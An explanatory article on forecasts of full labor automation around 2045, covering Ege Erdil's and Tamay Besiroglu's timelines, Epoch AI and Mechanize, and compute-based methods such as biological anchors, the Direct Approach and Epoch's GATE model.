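# Forecasts of full labor automation around 2045, and the broad estimates of required compute behind them

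## What is being forecast, by whom, and in what units

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or economic effect. They vary widely. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it would take more than a century. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, contrasted these two views and placed his own between them.

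In April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Ege Erdil on his podcast when to expect a drop-in replacement for a remote worker. Erdil said about 2045, and he had in mind an AI system that could do "literally everything" that people do remotely. Tamay Besiroglu, the other guest, suggested shortening Erdil's timeline by five years or 20%, which gives 2040 or 2041. Both expected AI to transform the economy, but they thought this would take far longer than most people in the industry did.

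### The forecasters and their company

Erdil and Besiroglu worked on the question at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organization that Besiroglu, Jaime Sevilla and others founded in 2022. Epoch keeps a database of notable AI models and estimates how much computation went into each. Companies seldom publish this figure, so estimating it takes some detective skill, as Sevilla, Epoch's director, told Daniel Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. Besiroglu was a graduate student doing economic research at Cambridge when he met Erdil, then a computer science undergraduate in Ankara, on a chat server for the forecasting site Metaculus. Epoch never had an official view on AI timelines. In a recorded conversation with Erdil in March 2025, their colleague Matthew Barnett guessed that his own timelines were the shortest at Epoch and Erdil's the longest.

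In April 2025 Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett launched the company Mechanize to "enable the full automation of the economy". On its website, the company put its market at the total wages paid worldwide, about $60 trillion a year, of which US workers earn about $18 trillion. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) describes a hostile reception. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, and other critics asked whether Epoch's research had been helping to develop the most capable models all along.

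Mechanize builds environments for reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. The model receives a task in a simulated workplace, such as fixing a bug in a large body of code. A grading program scores the attempt, and the score serves as the reward. AI labs buy these environments and do the training themselves. The founders started with software because code is easy to grade, according to Dina (2026) in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, but their long-term goal remained broader. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) quotes the company describing that goal as "the full automation of valuable work across the economy".

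Early in 2026, Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Dina reported that by August Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology. Google had completed the deal by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing Business Insider. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, more than ten engineers had also moved, and Guive Assadi was running what remained of the company.

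The founders stood to profit from automation when they gave their April 2025 forecasts. So did their interviewer, an investor in Mechanize who disclosed the stake alongside the episode. It is less clear whether this interest would favor earlier or later dates. A founder raising money against a $60 trillion market has reason to make automation look close. But a seller of training environments gains if labs believe that their models still lack important skills and need better training to acquire them, which is consistent with a late date. Erdil's long timeline also predates the company. In November 2023, in the dialogue *AI Timelines* with the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, he gave a median of 40 years for a similar event. His estimate had shortened by the time Mechanize appeared, so the company can hardly explain why it was originally long.

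### The events that forecasters date

Much of the apparent disagreement about "AGI", artificial general intelligence, comes from people dating different things.

The earliest milestone on most lists is the automation of AI research, or of the programming it involves. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Fully automating AI research requires more, since research also involves choosing problems and interpreting experiments. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of that by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%. Both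 forecasts cover only AI research and its programming, not other jobs. Many forecasters with early dates also expect automated research to lead to the automation of other work soon afterwards. Erdil rejects this separate claim, and also doubts that an AI researcher's job will be much easier to automate than remote work in general.

Erdil forecasts the full automation of remote work around 2045, meaning that AI will be able to do everything now done by people who can work from a computer. He uses a 2020 estimate by the economists Dingel and Neiman that such jobs account for 46% of US wages. Employers need not have adopted the AI for the forecast to be met, but it must be able to do all the tasks in a job. When Patel suggested that an AI able to book flights would be well on its way, Erdil answered that booking is a small part of what even a travel agent does all day.

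Full labor automation covers physical work as well as remote work, so it requires robots as well as software and cannot happen before all remote work is automated. Headlines about "full automation by 2045" are misleading because Erdil's date covers only remote work.

The last kind of event is economic. Forecasters ask when output will grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, or by more than 30% a year, which is what Epoch's researchers usually mean by explosive growth. Capable AI is not enough to reach either threshold, because firms also have to use it and the additional output has to show up in the national accounts.

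Erdil's own answers show how far the choice of event, and of occasion, moves the date.

| When Erdil answered | Event | Median, in years | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote | 40 | about 2063 |
| March 2025 | AI could do any job that people could in principle do remotely | 30 | about 2055 |
| March 2025 | US or world growth above 5% a year for a couple of years | 35 | about 2060 |
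| April 2025 | AI can do literally everything done remotely | 20 | about 2045 |

The two March 2025 answers come from one conversation, and they are five years apart because Erdil thinks growth will not speed up much until AI has automated a good part of the economy. The median then fell by ten years within weeks, between March and April, which is harder to explain. The two events are worded almost identically, and the April essay, which derives its figure from revenue and computing power, does not mention the earlier figure. Patel headed that part of the interview "AGI will take another 3 decades", although 2045 was two decades away. The 2045 date is probably best treated as a round number that could be off by a decade in either direction.

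Comparisons between forecasters need at least as much care. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots Erdil and Besiroglu on one chart with Amodei, Kokotajlo and others, under a shared definition: most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. It acknowledges that this definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. The fit is poor for Erdil, because he forecasts the automation of "literally everything", which could come many years after "most". Besiroglu made the same distinction on Patel's podcast before giving any date.

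### What a median does and does not say

All these dates are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened by then. A median is not the date on which the forecaster expects the event, and it doesn't show how widely the probability spreads on either side.

Erdil's essay gives a median of about 20 years for full automation of remote work and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. That leaves 20% for the decade from 2035 to 2045 and 50% for later or never. A constant chance of about 3.4% a year would produce nearly the same forecast, with 29% after ten years and 50% after twenty. Erdil does not reason from a constant yearly chance, but the comparison shows roughly how flat his forecast is. Neither full automation in 2033 nor its absence in 2055 would refute it. Someone with the same 2045 median who put only 5% on the first ten years could have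 a very different opinion about what to prepare for.

The median forecast for 30% growth can be later than the median for the AI capabilities it requires, because growth might not follow from them. Barnett put those capabilities 10 to 15 years away, perhaps less, but was only 70 to 80% sure that such growth would follow even from AI as good as humans at everything and cheap to run. If that probability is 75%, the chance of 30% growth reaches one half only when the chance of the capabilities reaches two thirds (0.5 ÷ 0.75). Erdil and Barnett discuss this effect, which pushed Barnett's median for 30% growth out to about 20 years or slightly more. Barnett called that median almost misleading, because much of the delay reflects doubt about economics rather than a belief that the technology will be late.

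### Computation and its units

Erdil and Besiroglu reason largely from computing power. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a computer adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that researchers write them in powers of ten (5e25 means 5 × 10²⁵) and compare them by orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and the number of OOMs between two quantities is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio.

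Because growth compounds, growth rates are best compared in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Sevilla told Filan in 2024 that the computation used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year, while chip performance at a given numerical precision was improving by about 35% a year. In OOMs the rates are 0.60 and 0.13 a year, so the first is less than five times the second, not twelve times as Filan first thought. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies training computation by about a million, and the second multiplies chip performance by about twenty. Most of the difference came from companies spending more money, so forecasts of this type depend on how long spending can keep growing.

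Training compute is the computation used to make a model. A developer pays for it once, and forecasters state it as a total in FLOP. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model for as long as anyone uses it. Forecasters often give it as a rate, in FLOP per second, because the rate limits how many AI workers can be active at the same time. Erdil assumes a human brain performs about 1e15 FLOP per second and estimates that all of NVIDIA's data-center chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4e21, the raw throughput of four million brains. The two quantities are easy to confuse. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP in total, which matches Besiroglu's rough figure for the "training" a person receives in a lifetime.

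Physical computation is only part of the story, since better methods get more out of the same chips. Epoch estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was falling about threefold a year. Effective compute (eFLOP) folds this in:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

If efficiency grows threefold a year, a training run of 1e25 FLOP two years after the base year counts as 9e25 eFLOP. If physical compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or about 1.1 OOMs.

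The second factor is much less certain than the first. Sevilla's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Training it cost perhaps $100,000, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it five years later for about $700. The cost therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which is somewhat less than the threefold gain claimed for algorithms alone, even though it includes the effect of cheaper hardware. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one small model and the original cost is a guess. Erdil, who helped to produce estimates of this sort, has the more general worry that many important innovations seem to work only at large scale, in which case no single multiplier describes progress for both small and large models.

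GATE, in the last row, is Epoch's 2025 model of AI investment, automation and growth. Erdil presented it that March on the Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?* (2025).

| Reference point | Training compute, in FLOP | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | about 1e24 | Besiroglu's order-of-magnitude estimate |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | about 2e25 | Outside estimates; OpenAI published no figure |
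| Gemini Ultra (Google, 2023) | about 5e25 | Epoch's estimate, which could be off by a factor of five |
| GATE's value for early 2025 | 5e25 | An input to the model |

By these figures, developers passed the compute of a human lifetime some years ago, and the early-2025 value is 50 times (1.7 OOMs) higher. Yet the models of early 2025 could not do all remote work. Either a lifetime of human learning is the wrong yardstick or AI uses computation less efficiently than a brain does. In both cases, the compute requirement (the effective training compute at which AI could do a given task, or all tasks) is higher still, by an amount that nobody has measured.

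## How a wide range of compute requirements becomes a forecast date

Forecasters can put a probability distribution over the compute requirement without measuring it, then compare that distribution with the projected growth of compute to get a probability for every year. Ajeya Cotra popularized the approach in 2020, and Epoch's researchers have worked with versions of it since.

### The calculation

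The calculation has three steps.

1. Choose a distribution for the compute requirement, R. Since R could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, the forecaster works with its base-10 logarithm and writes F(x) for the probability that log R is at most x.
2. Project C(t), the effective compute of the largest training run in year t. It grows as companies spend more, chips improve and algorithms become more efficient.
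3. Find the probability that compute has reached the requirement by year t:

P(automation by t) = F(log C(t))

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that 1e30 eFLOP would be enough for full labor automation, and expects a training run of that size in 2029. The forecaster's probability of automation by 2029 is then 30%. The median forecast is the year in which the forecaster expects training runs to reach a size that has a 50% chance of being enough.

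The formula assumes that automation follows as soon as someone can train a large enough model. Regulation or a shortage of suitable data could delay it. The compute requirement stays fixed over time because effective compute already counts better algorithms as extra compute.

The simplest choice for F is a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude (OOM) between 10^a and 10^b the same probability. Within that range, F(x) = (x − a)/(b − a). If compute grows by g OOMs a year, the chance that automation arrives in a given year, as seen from today, is g/(b − a). Over a range of 15 OOMs, growth of 1.1 OOMs a year gives a chance of about 7% a year, and growth of 0.4 OOMs gives under 3%. Forecasts of this type therefore put a lot of probability on the near future, while compute is still growing fast, even when their medians are late. In his March 2025 conversation with Barnett, Erdil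 agreed that the next five years were the most likely five-year period for the transformation, although his median was 30 years away.

### Why every order of magnitude gets the same probability

For someone who knows only that R lies between 1e26 and 1e41, a log-uniform prior is a reasonable way to express not knowing its scale. It gives each order of magnitude the same probability, so the step from 1e27 to 1e28 gets as much as the step from 1e37 to 1e38. Spreading the probability evenly over the numbers themselves would put 90% of it between 1e40 and 1e41, because nine-tenths of the numbers in the range lie there. The forecaster would then be almost certain that the requirement is enormous, without having any evidence for it.

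One objection is that the endpoints are arbitrary. A log-uniform prior needs them, because spreading probability equally over infinitely many orders of magnitude would give each one zero. The endpoints also determine the median, which lies halfway between them on the log scale, so raising the upper endpoint by six orders of magnitude raises the median by three.

Some evidence supports the lower endpoint, because models trained with roughly 1e26 eFLOP cannot do all remote work. This leaves open how much their failure should also count against slightly larger values. Forecasters usually base the upper endpoint on evolution, which produced the human brain with a finite amount of computation. Erdil said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that a requirement much above 1e40 eFLOP would conflict with that evidence.

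Evolution is a weak guide to how much compute a different process would need. Erdil thought it was probably less efficient than machine learning, which would make 1e40 too high. He also noted that evolution had hundreds of millions of years and could collect data from the real world, while AI developers have little time and may lack such data. Evolution's total therefore shows that one process succeeded with roughly that much compute, but does not guarantee that training neural networks would. The objection is correct about the median, since a forecaster who picks an upper endpoint has largely picked a date.

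### Where the ranges came from

In the 1990s Ray Kurzweil and others compared the falling price of computers with the estimated power of the human brain. They expected human-level AI sometime between 2010 and 2030, when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. Cotra told Filan in 2021 that these dates were too early because they left out the work of finding a program like the brain's for such a computer to run.

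Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, estimated how much compute that search would take. She wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know whether there was a serious chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. She defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubled in about two and a half years instead of 25.

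Cotra started from the same figure for the brain that Erdil uses, 1e15 FLOP per second, which assumes that each synapse fires about once a second and does one to ten operations each time. She subtracted one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, then added about two because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. A camera, for instance, is bulkier than an eye and records less detail. This gave a model one order of magnitude larger than the brain. Using trends in how training compute grows with model size, she derived three estimates of the compute needed to train it, ranging from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP.

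Other anchors widened the range, from the computation of a human lifetime at the low end to that of evolution, about 1e41 FLOP, at the high end. The combined distribution from all six anchors covered about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra then used the date when the required computation would become affordable as a stand-in for the date of transformative AI.

Cotra considered this spread an improvement on earlier discussion of timelines, in which people tended to expect human-level AI either any day now or in some 70 years. Her anchors gave reasons to assign probability to the years in between. They did not narrow the uncertainty much, and she thought people should remain very uncertain after reading her report.

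In 2021 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to do without any estimate of the brain. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, treated AI research as a series of trials, each of which might have produced artificial general intelligence but had not. The starting point was Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of success when the only evidence is a record of past trials. In the simplest version of Davidson's framework, if p is the chance of success on the first trial and n trials have failed, the chance of success within the next m trials is:

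m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

With one trial a year from 1956, there were 65 failures by the end of 2020, and 16 more trials would follow by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule sets p, the probability of success in the first trial, at one half, which gives a 16/82 chance of success by the end of 2036, or about 20%. Davidson thought one half was far too optimistic for the first year of AI research and preferred a value such as 1/300, which gives 16/380, or about 4%.

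Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the compute of the largest AI systems, rather than as a year, because nobody knew what order of magnitude of effort AGI would take. Compute grows fast, so many of these trials fit into a few years, which raises the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 to 15%. The overall estimate, which also gave weight to trials based on years and on researchers' time, was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

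Davidson's formula is a broad prior with no upper endpoint, and each further order of magnitude gets somewhat less probability than the one before. This removes the arbitrary choice of an endpoint but makes the forecast depend on another arbitrary choice, the first-trial probability. Davidson found that this input affected the result more than any other. When each trial was a year, raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 increased the estimate for 2036 from 1% to 9%.

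### The Direct Approach and its upper bound

Epoch's own contribution tried to replace the analogies with measurements. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, complained that Cotra's model had too many free parameters and made no predictions about intermediate milestones, so nobody could test it against existing systems. Their alternative, which Epoch called the Direct Approach, starts from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022:

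L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is a language model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that no amount of training can remove, because human text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and together they measure how much the model's text differs statistically from human text.

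The smaller this difference, the more text a judge has to read to tell the two apart. For an ideal judge, the number of tokens needed is inversely proportional to the difference. Human judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied this number by a "slowdown factor" to get what they called the model's k-performance. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell an AI's play from another grandmaster's. Since most games end well before that, the AI is presumably about as good as a grandmaster. Similarly, an AI could presumably do scientific work if an expert would have to read more than a whole paper to recognize it.

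With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the removable error falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15. A tenfold increase in k-performance therefore takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, so modest uncertainty about the required k-performance becomes very large uncertainty about the required compute. Epoch AI built an interactive version of the model in 2023 and based the inputs on a staff poll. The 80% interval for the required k-performance ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone covers about 13 orders of magnitude of compute. The slowdown factor, with a median of 53, was also a guess. The middle values of both imply a requirement of around 1e35 FLOP. The range of compute estimates was almost as wide as Cotra's, even though the scaling law was fitted to real models, because the most important inputs were still matters of opinion.

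Barnett and Besiroglu also warned that their figures were an upper bound. An AI that nobody can distinguish from a human expert must be about as competent as the expert, but an AI can be very competent without resembling a human. Go programs, for example, play superbly while making moves no human would. Training a model to imitate people closely is one way to automate a task, and other ways may need less compute. The bound is also uncertain because it depends on the scaling law holding over many more orders of magnitude than anyone has tested.

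Epoch made two adjustments to the original distribution. First, the distribution gave some probability to requirements that developers had already met, so Epoch updated it on the fact that training runs of about 1e25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. The update also lowered the probability of requirements just above 1e25, instead of only cutting off everything below it, because a failure at that level makes those requirements less likely too. Second, to bring the upper bound closer to a central estimate, Epoch multiplied each value's distance from 1e25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A requirement of 1e35 becomes about 1e32. Epoch gave no derivation for this fraction, which lowered the middle of the distribution by three orders of magnitude.

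Epoch estimated dates by running many simulations. Each one sampled a compute requirement, a rate of algorithmic progress, a path for spending and a path for the amount of computation a dollar buys. The probability for a given year was the share of simulations in which effective compute exceeded the requirement by then. Epoch capped spending on a training run at a share of gross world product, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level.

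The median was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch presented this as an extrapolation of trends, not as its authors' considered view. Still, the result suggests that a broad prior need not lead to a late date, because this prior was very broad and the median was six years away.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, experimented with the interactive model in 2024. Plausible changes to the slowdown factor and the required k-performance moved the median a few decades later. Changes in the other direction made little difference, because the model already excluded past dates. The default median was about two decades earlier than Cotra's, a gap as long as the time from 2025 to Erdil's date, but Convergence Analysis thought the two forecasts fairly similar given how much they moved when the inputs changed.

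### Counting capabilities

On Patel's podcast in April 2025, Besiroglu argued from past progress rather than from a distribution. The argument began with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that helped to set off the current AI boom. Since then, the training compute of the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained perhaps three major capabilities: playing complex games, using language, and the abstract reasoning required for coding and mathematics. This works out to about one capability for every three orders of magnitude.

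Besiroglu then listed three capabilities that AI might still need before it could do all remote work: coherence over long periods, the ability to act independently, and a full understanding of images and other media. At one capability per three OOMs of compute, these would take about nine more OOMs. Epoch's analysis of energy supply and chip production suggested that only three or four OOMs were left before computing infrastructure would start to absorb a substantial share of world output. Erdil had given Barnett the same count a month earlier. He expected one more capability by the end of the decade, probably not independent action, and slower progress after that.

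Progress after 2030 depends on how far growth slows. If developers gained 3.5 OOMs by 2030 and spending then stayed flat, chips improving by 0.13 OOMs a year would take about 42 years to supply the other 5.5 OOMs, which is much later than 2045. Algorithmic progress would shorten the wait, but by less than it seems, because algorithms also improved between 2012 and 2025, so past capabilities each required more than three OOMs when measured in effective compute.

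Patel objected that recent new capabilities had required little extra compute. Developers had used perhaps 1% more to turn language models into chatbots, and later into reasoning models. Besiroglu replied that these steps looked easy only in retrospect. Building a reasoning model in 2015 would first have required tens of thousands of chips, trillions of tokens of data and years of engineering. This is a good reply to the claim that each capability requires almost no resources, but it leaves open whether the models of 2025 already had most of the foundations for the next capability.

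The count of missing capabilities is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody has a rule for deciding what makes one capability. The list could be too short or too long. Barnett thought that three or four remaining areas would imply a wait of only 10 to 15 years. Erdil suspected that there were more, because people had repeatedly noticed new gaps once AI filled the old ones. He said that someone in 2010 could equally have claimed that only one or two things were left. If he is right, the number of missing capabilities is unknown and the argument cannot produce a date. The argument still gives a reason to measure progress in orders of magnitude of compute instead of years, and so to expect slower progress when compute growth slows.

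### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Epoch. Suppose effective compute is 1e26 eFLOP in 2025 and keeps growing at its recent rate of 1.1 OOMs a year until 2030, then grows by 0.4 OOMs a year.

A drop from 1.1 to 0.4 requires slower progress in algorithms as well as slower growth in spending. Erdil gave a reason to expect both on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Algorithmic efficiency cannot have grown threefold a year for very long. Over 35 years, that rate amounts to 17 OOMs, which would imply that researchers around 1990 would have needed more computation to find the brain's algorithm than evolution used. The fast rate probably began with the deep-learning era, when compute was also growing fast. Algorithmic progress may therefore depend on large experiments, in which case it will slow when compute growth does.

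On these assumptions, compute reaches 1e31.5 in 2030. If the median requirement is 1e36.5, the remaining five OOMs take 12.5 years at the slower rate of 0.4 OOMs a year, so the median date is about 2042. Without the slowdown, the full 10.5 OOMs from 2025 take 9.5 years, and the median date is about 2034. With the slowdown but a median requirement of 1e33.5, the median date is 2035.

The table applies these paths to log-uniform priors.

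| Range of the requirement, in eFLOP | Growth after 2030, in OOMs a year | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2045 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 to 1e47 | 0.4 | 26% | 36% | 55% | about 2042 |
| 1e26 to 1e47 | 1.1 | 26% | 52% | 100% | about 2034 |
| 1e26 to 1e41 | 0.4 | 37% | 50% | 77% | 2035 |
| 1e31.5 to 1e41.5 | 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% | about 2042 |

The first and last rows have the same median date although one range is more than twice as wide as the other, so width alone does not delay the median. It does change the chance of early automation, which is 26% by 2030 with the wide range and zero with the narrow one. A broad prior leads to a late median mainly because current models fix its lower end, so widening it means raising the upper end, which also raises the center. Extending the upper end from 1e41 to 1e47 delays the median by about seven years, and removing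 the slowdown brings it forward by about eight. The center of the range and the slowdown therefore matter at least as much to the date as the width does, and someone who accepts a very broad prior can still expect automation in the mid-2030s.

### What Erdil and Besiroglu relied on

Besiroglu helped create the Direct Approach, and both forecasters used the count of capabilities. Erdil also used a broad prior, though less formally than in the example. He told Barnett that he saw no clear trend in AI's ability to act independently, so he fell back on an "evolutionary prior", an uncertain guess based on how much useful computation evolution might have involved, given that the compute used to train existing models had not been enough. This prior gave much of its probability to outcomes in which even 1e30 or 1e31 FLOP would be too little.

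Erdil put a 20% to 25% chance on matching the human brain by the end of the decade, at about 1e30 FLOP, if compute was the main driver of progress. He lowered this to about 15% to allow for the possibility that it was not. A log-uniform prior from 1e26 to his ceiling of 1e40 FLOP would put 29% of the probability at or below 1e30 FLOP, so his first estimate is only a little more pessimistic than a flat prior.

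Those doubts arose because developers had already matched the brain's computation, but large gaps remained. Erdil concluded that the brain's "software" was much better than AI's. He said he did not know how to judge the speed at which AI was catching up, but a forecast based on effective compute requires an estimate of it.

Epoch's model *GATE* (2025) uses the same kind of input, since it links the stock of effective compute to the tasks that AI can automate. Erdil recalled a default requirement of about 1e36 eFLOP for full automation, which put it 10 to 15 years away, between 2035 and 2040. These dates are earlier than the illustrative 2042, partly because in GATE the output from early automation can pay for more compute. Erdil emphasized that the model was not meant to be predictive.

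The 2045 date comes from Erdil's April 2025 essay. He derived his 20-year median from revenue growth and the inference compute of the world's human brains, and did not use a distribution over training compute.

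## Why automation arrives task by task in Epoch's GATE model

A forecast built on a single compute requirement leaves out the years before AI reaches it. AI that could do a third of all tasks would already change the economy, and the revenue could pay for larger training runs. Erdil started the GATE project at Epoch to study this feedback. In GATE, each task has its own compute requirement, so AI takes over tasks one after another as training runs grow, until all labor is automated.

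### From investment to output and back

Each year, the economy in GATE divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and three kinds of spending on AI: making chips, designing better chips, and improving algorithms. The AI spending adds to the world's stock of effective compute. Part of the stock trains models and the rest runs them. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, and more inference compute lets more AI workers do each one. Output then rises, and some of the increase goes back into AI.

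Several frictions slow the loop. Chips cost much more to make when production expands quickly, because a new factory takes about two years to build. Roughly 30% of installed chips fail each year. Research also gets harder as it succeeds. For algorithms, the growth rate of efficiency is

g = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where S is algorithmic efficiency relative to 2025 and I is annual research spending. A positive φ means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and a λ below 1 means that doubling the spending less than doubles the growth rate. The constant θ fits the formula to the current pace of progress. Chip design follows the same formula with different numbers.

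Epoch AI assumed that algorithms would initially improve by 70% a year. Its researchers had estimated a much faster threefold yearly gain for language models, but they expected progress toward automating every task to be slower than progress on narrow benchmarks. They also capped the total gain after 2025 at a factor of 10,000, though they called this cap highly speculative and thought that anything from 100 to 1e12 was plausible.

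In GATE, an imaginary planner makes all the spending decisions. The planner foresees how the economy will develop and chooses the spending that gives the average household the most benefit from consumption over time. By default, the planner is certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

### Which tasks AI can do

At the start of 2025, the largest training run in GATE is 5e25 eFLOP and AI can do about 10% of tasks. Epoch chose the 10% figure so that the share of world output spent on running AI in the model would match the actual share. It is not based on a count of jobs.

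The share stays at 10% until effective training compute reaches a threshold near 1e30.5 eFLOP. It then rises in a straight line on a log scale until AI can do everything, at 1e36.5 eFLOP. If x is the base-10 logarithm of effective training compute, the share between these two points is

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (x − 30.5) / 6

Each OOM therefore adds 15 percentage points.

The upper point comes from Cotra's biological anchors, with a range from 1e33 to 1e41, so the uncertainty in that report also applies to GATE. The threshold is set by a parameter called the FLOP gap fraction. The starting run is 10.8 OOMs below the requirement for full automation, and the default fraction of 55% spreads new automation over roughly the last six of these. If the fraction were zero, all the remaining tasks would become automatable at once when training runs reached the full requirement, while a fraction of one would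 mean that automation was already advancing steadily at the scale of 2025 training runs.

Epoch AI acknowledged that its evidence for this setting was weak. Its researchers drew on studies that expected substantial automation within a decade, and assumed that training compute would grow by 5 OOMs in that time. That is 0.5 OOMs a year, slower than the growth Sevilla had described for physical compute alone. Effective compute had recently grown by 1.1 OOMs a year, and at that rate training runs would reach the threshold in under five years. The default threshold may therefore be too low, given the studies it was based on.

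The idea of a gap comes from Davidson's later work at Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). It asked how much more effective compute it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or 4 orders of magnitude.

Davidson expected a wide gap mainly because AI has different strengths from people. It does best where training data is plentiful, tasks are short, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. Davidson expected models to solve some language benchmarks with about 4 orders of magnitude less training compute than others, and the tasks in a whole economy vary much more than language benchmarks do. History also suggests a wide gap. Most people worked on farms in 1700, and machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive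 tasks of that time without coming close to doing all of them.

There are also reasons to expect a narrow gap. A human brain has only about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and making a language model three times larger takes about ten times more training compute. If a chimpanzee could not do even 20% of human tasks, a tenfold increase in training compute might separate very limited AI from AI that can do everything. Automating a fifth of a job is also hard when its tasks depend on each other, and firms usually take decades to reorganize work around a new technology. If AI improves quickly, it might be able to do the whole job before they finish.

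Davidson pointed out that the chimpanzee comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, which ignores AI's uneven strengths. This is a serious weakness, because that unevenness is the main reason to expect a wide gap. Davidson still estimated about a 60% chance that AI would go from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than five years.

GATE ranks tasks by the compute needed to automate them, but it doesn't identify which actual tasks come first. Checking whether AI learns law before plumbing therefore can't test the model's assumed relationship between compute and automation. A test would need a measure of the share of all economically useful tasks that AI can do, and forecasters don't have a good one.

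### What it costs to run an AI worker

A model can sometimes do a harder task by using more compute while running, for instance to reason for longer or to try many answers and pick the best. In GATE, 2 OOMs of extra inference compute substitute for 1 OOM of training compute, up to a limit of 5 OOMs of inference, which replace 2.5 OOMs of training. New automation can therefore begin with a training run of about 1e28 eFLOP instead of 1e30.5, and full automation becomes possible at 1e34. The 1e28 run is only 2.3 OOMs above the starting run, about two years of growth at the recent rate.

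Running costs rise with the difficulty of the task. GATE numbers the tasks from i = 0 for the easiest to i = 1 for the hardest. The compute needed to match one human worker for a year is

R = 10^(15 + 9i) × max(1, required training / largest training run)²

The easiest task requires 1e15 eFLOP a year, a figure based on early software for recognizing printed characters. The hardest requires 1e24, which is the estimated computation of a human brain over a year (about 3e22 FLOP) raised by one or two orders of magnitude because the brain is very efficient. The second factor is the extra inference compute needed to make up for too little training. If the largest training run is ten times too small for a task, each AI worker needs 100 times more compute to run. At the limit, a shortfall of 2.5 orders of magnitude, each needs 100,000 times more.

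AI that can do a task might still do little of it, because there may not be enough compute to run it widely. GATE starts with 1e28 FLOP a year for running AI. Even if AI had enough training to do the hardest task, this would supply the equivalent of only 10,000 workers for it, or a tenth of one worker at the maximum penalty. By comparison, the human labor force is 3.6 billion.

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub asked for a clearer account of the trade-off between training compute and runtime compute. The largest models usually have the highest price per token, so more training doesn't obviously make a task cheaper to run. It would if a larger model needed far fewer tokens to finish the task, but Golub wanted to see this worked out in numbers.

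### Why the remaining tasks hold back output

GATE combines the work done on all tasks into one quantity, effective labor:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the number of workers, human and AI, on task i. World output is proportional to T^0.65 × K^0.35, where K is ordinary capital. The default value of ρ is −0.65. Because ρ is negative, tasks complement each other, so more work on one task is worth less when the others stay the same. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but no additional nurses can't treat unlimited patients.

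Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. When productivity rises in only some activities, their products become cheap and the other activities take up a growing share of spending. Overall growth then depends more and more on the activities that have not improved.

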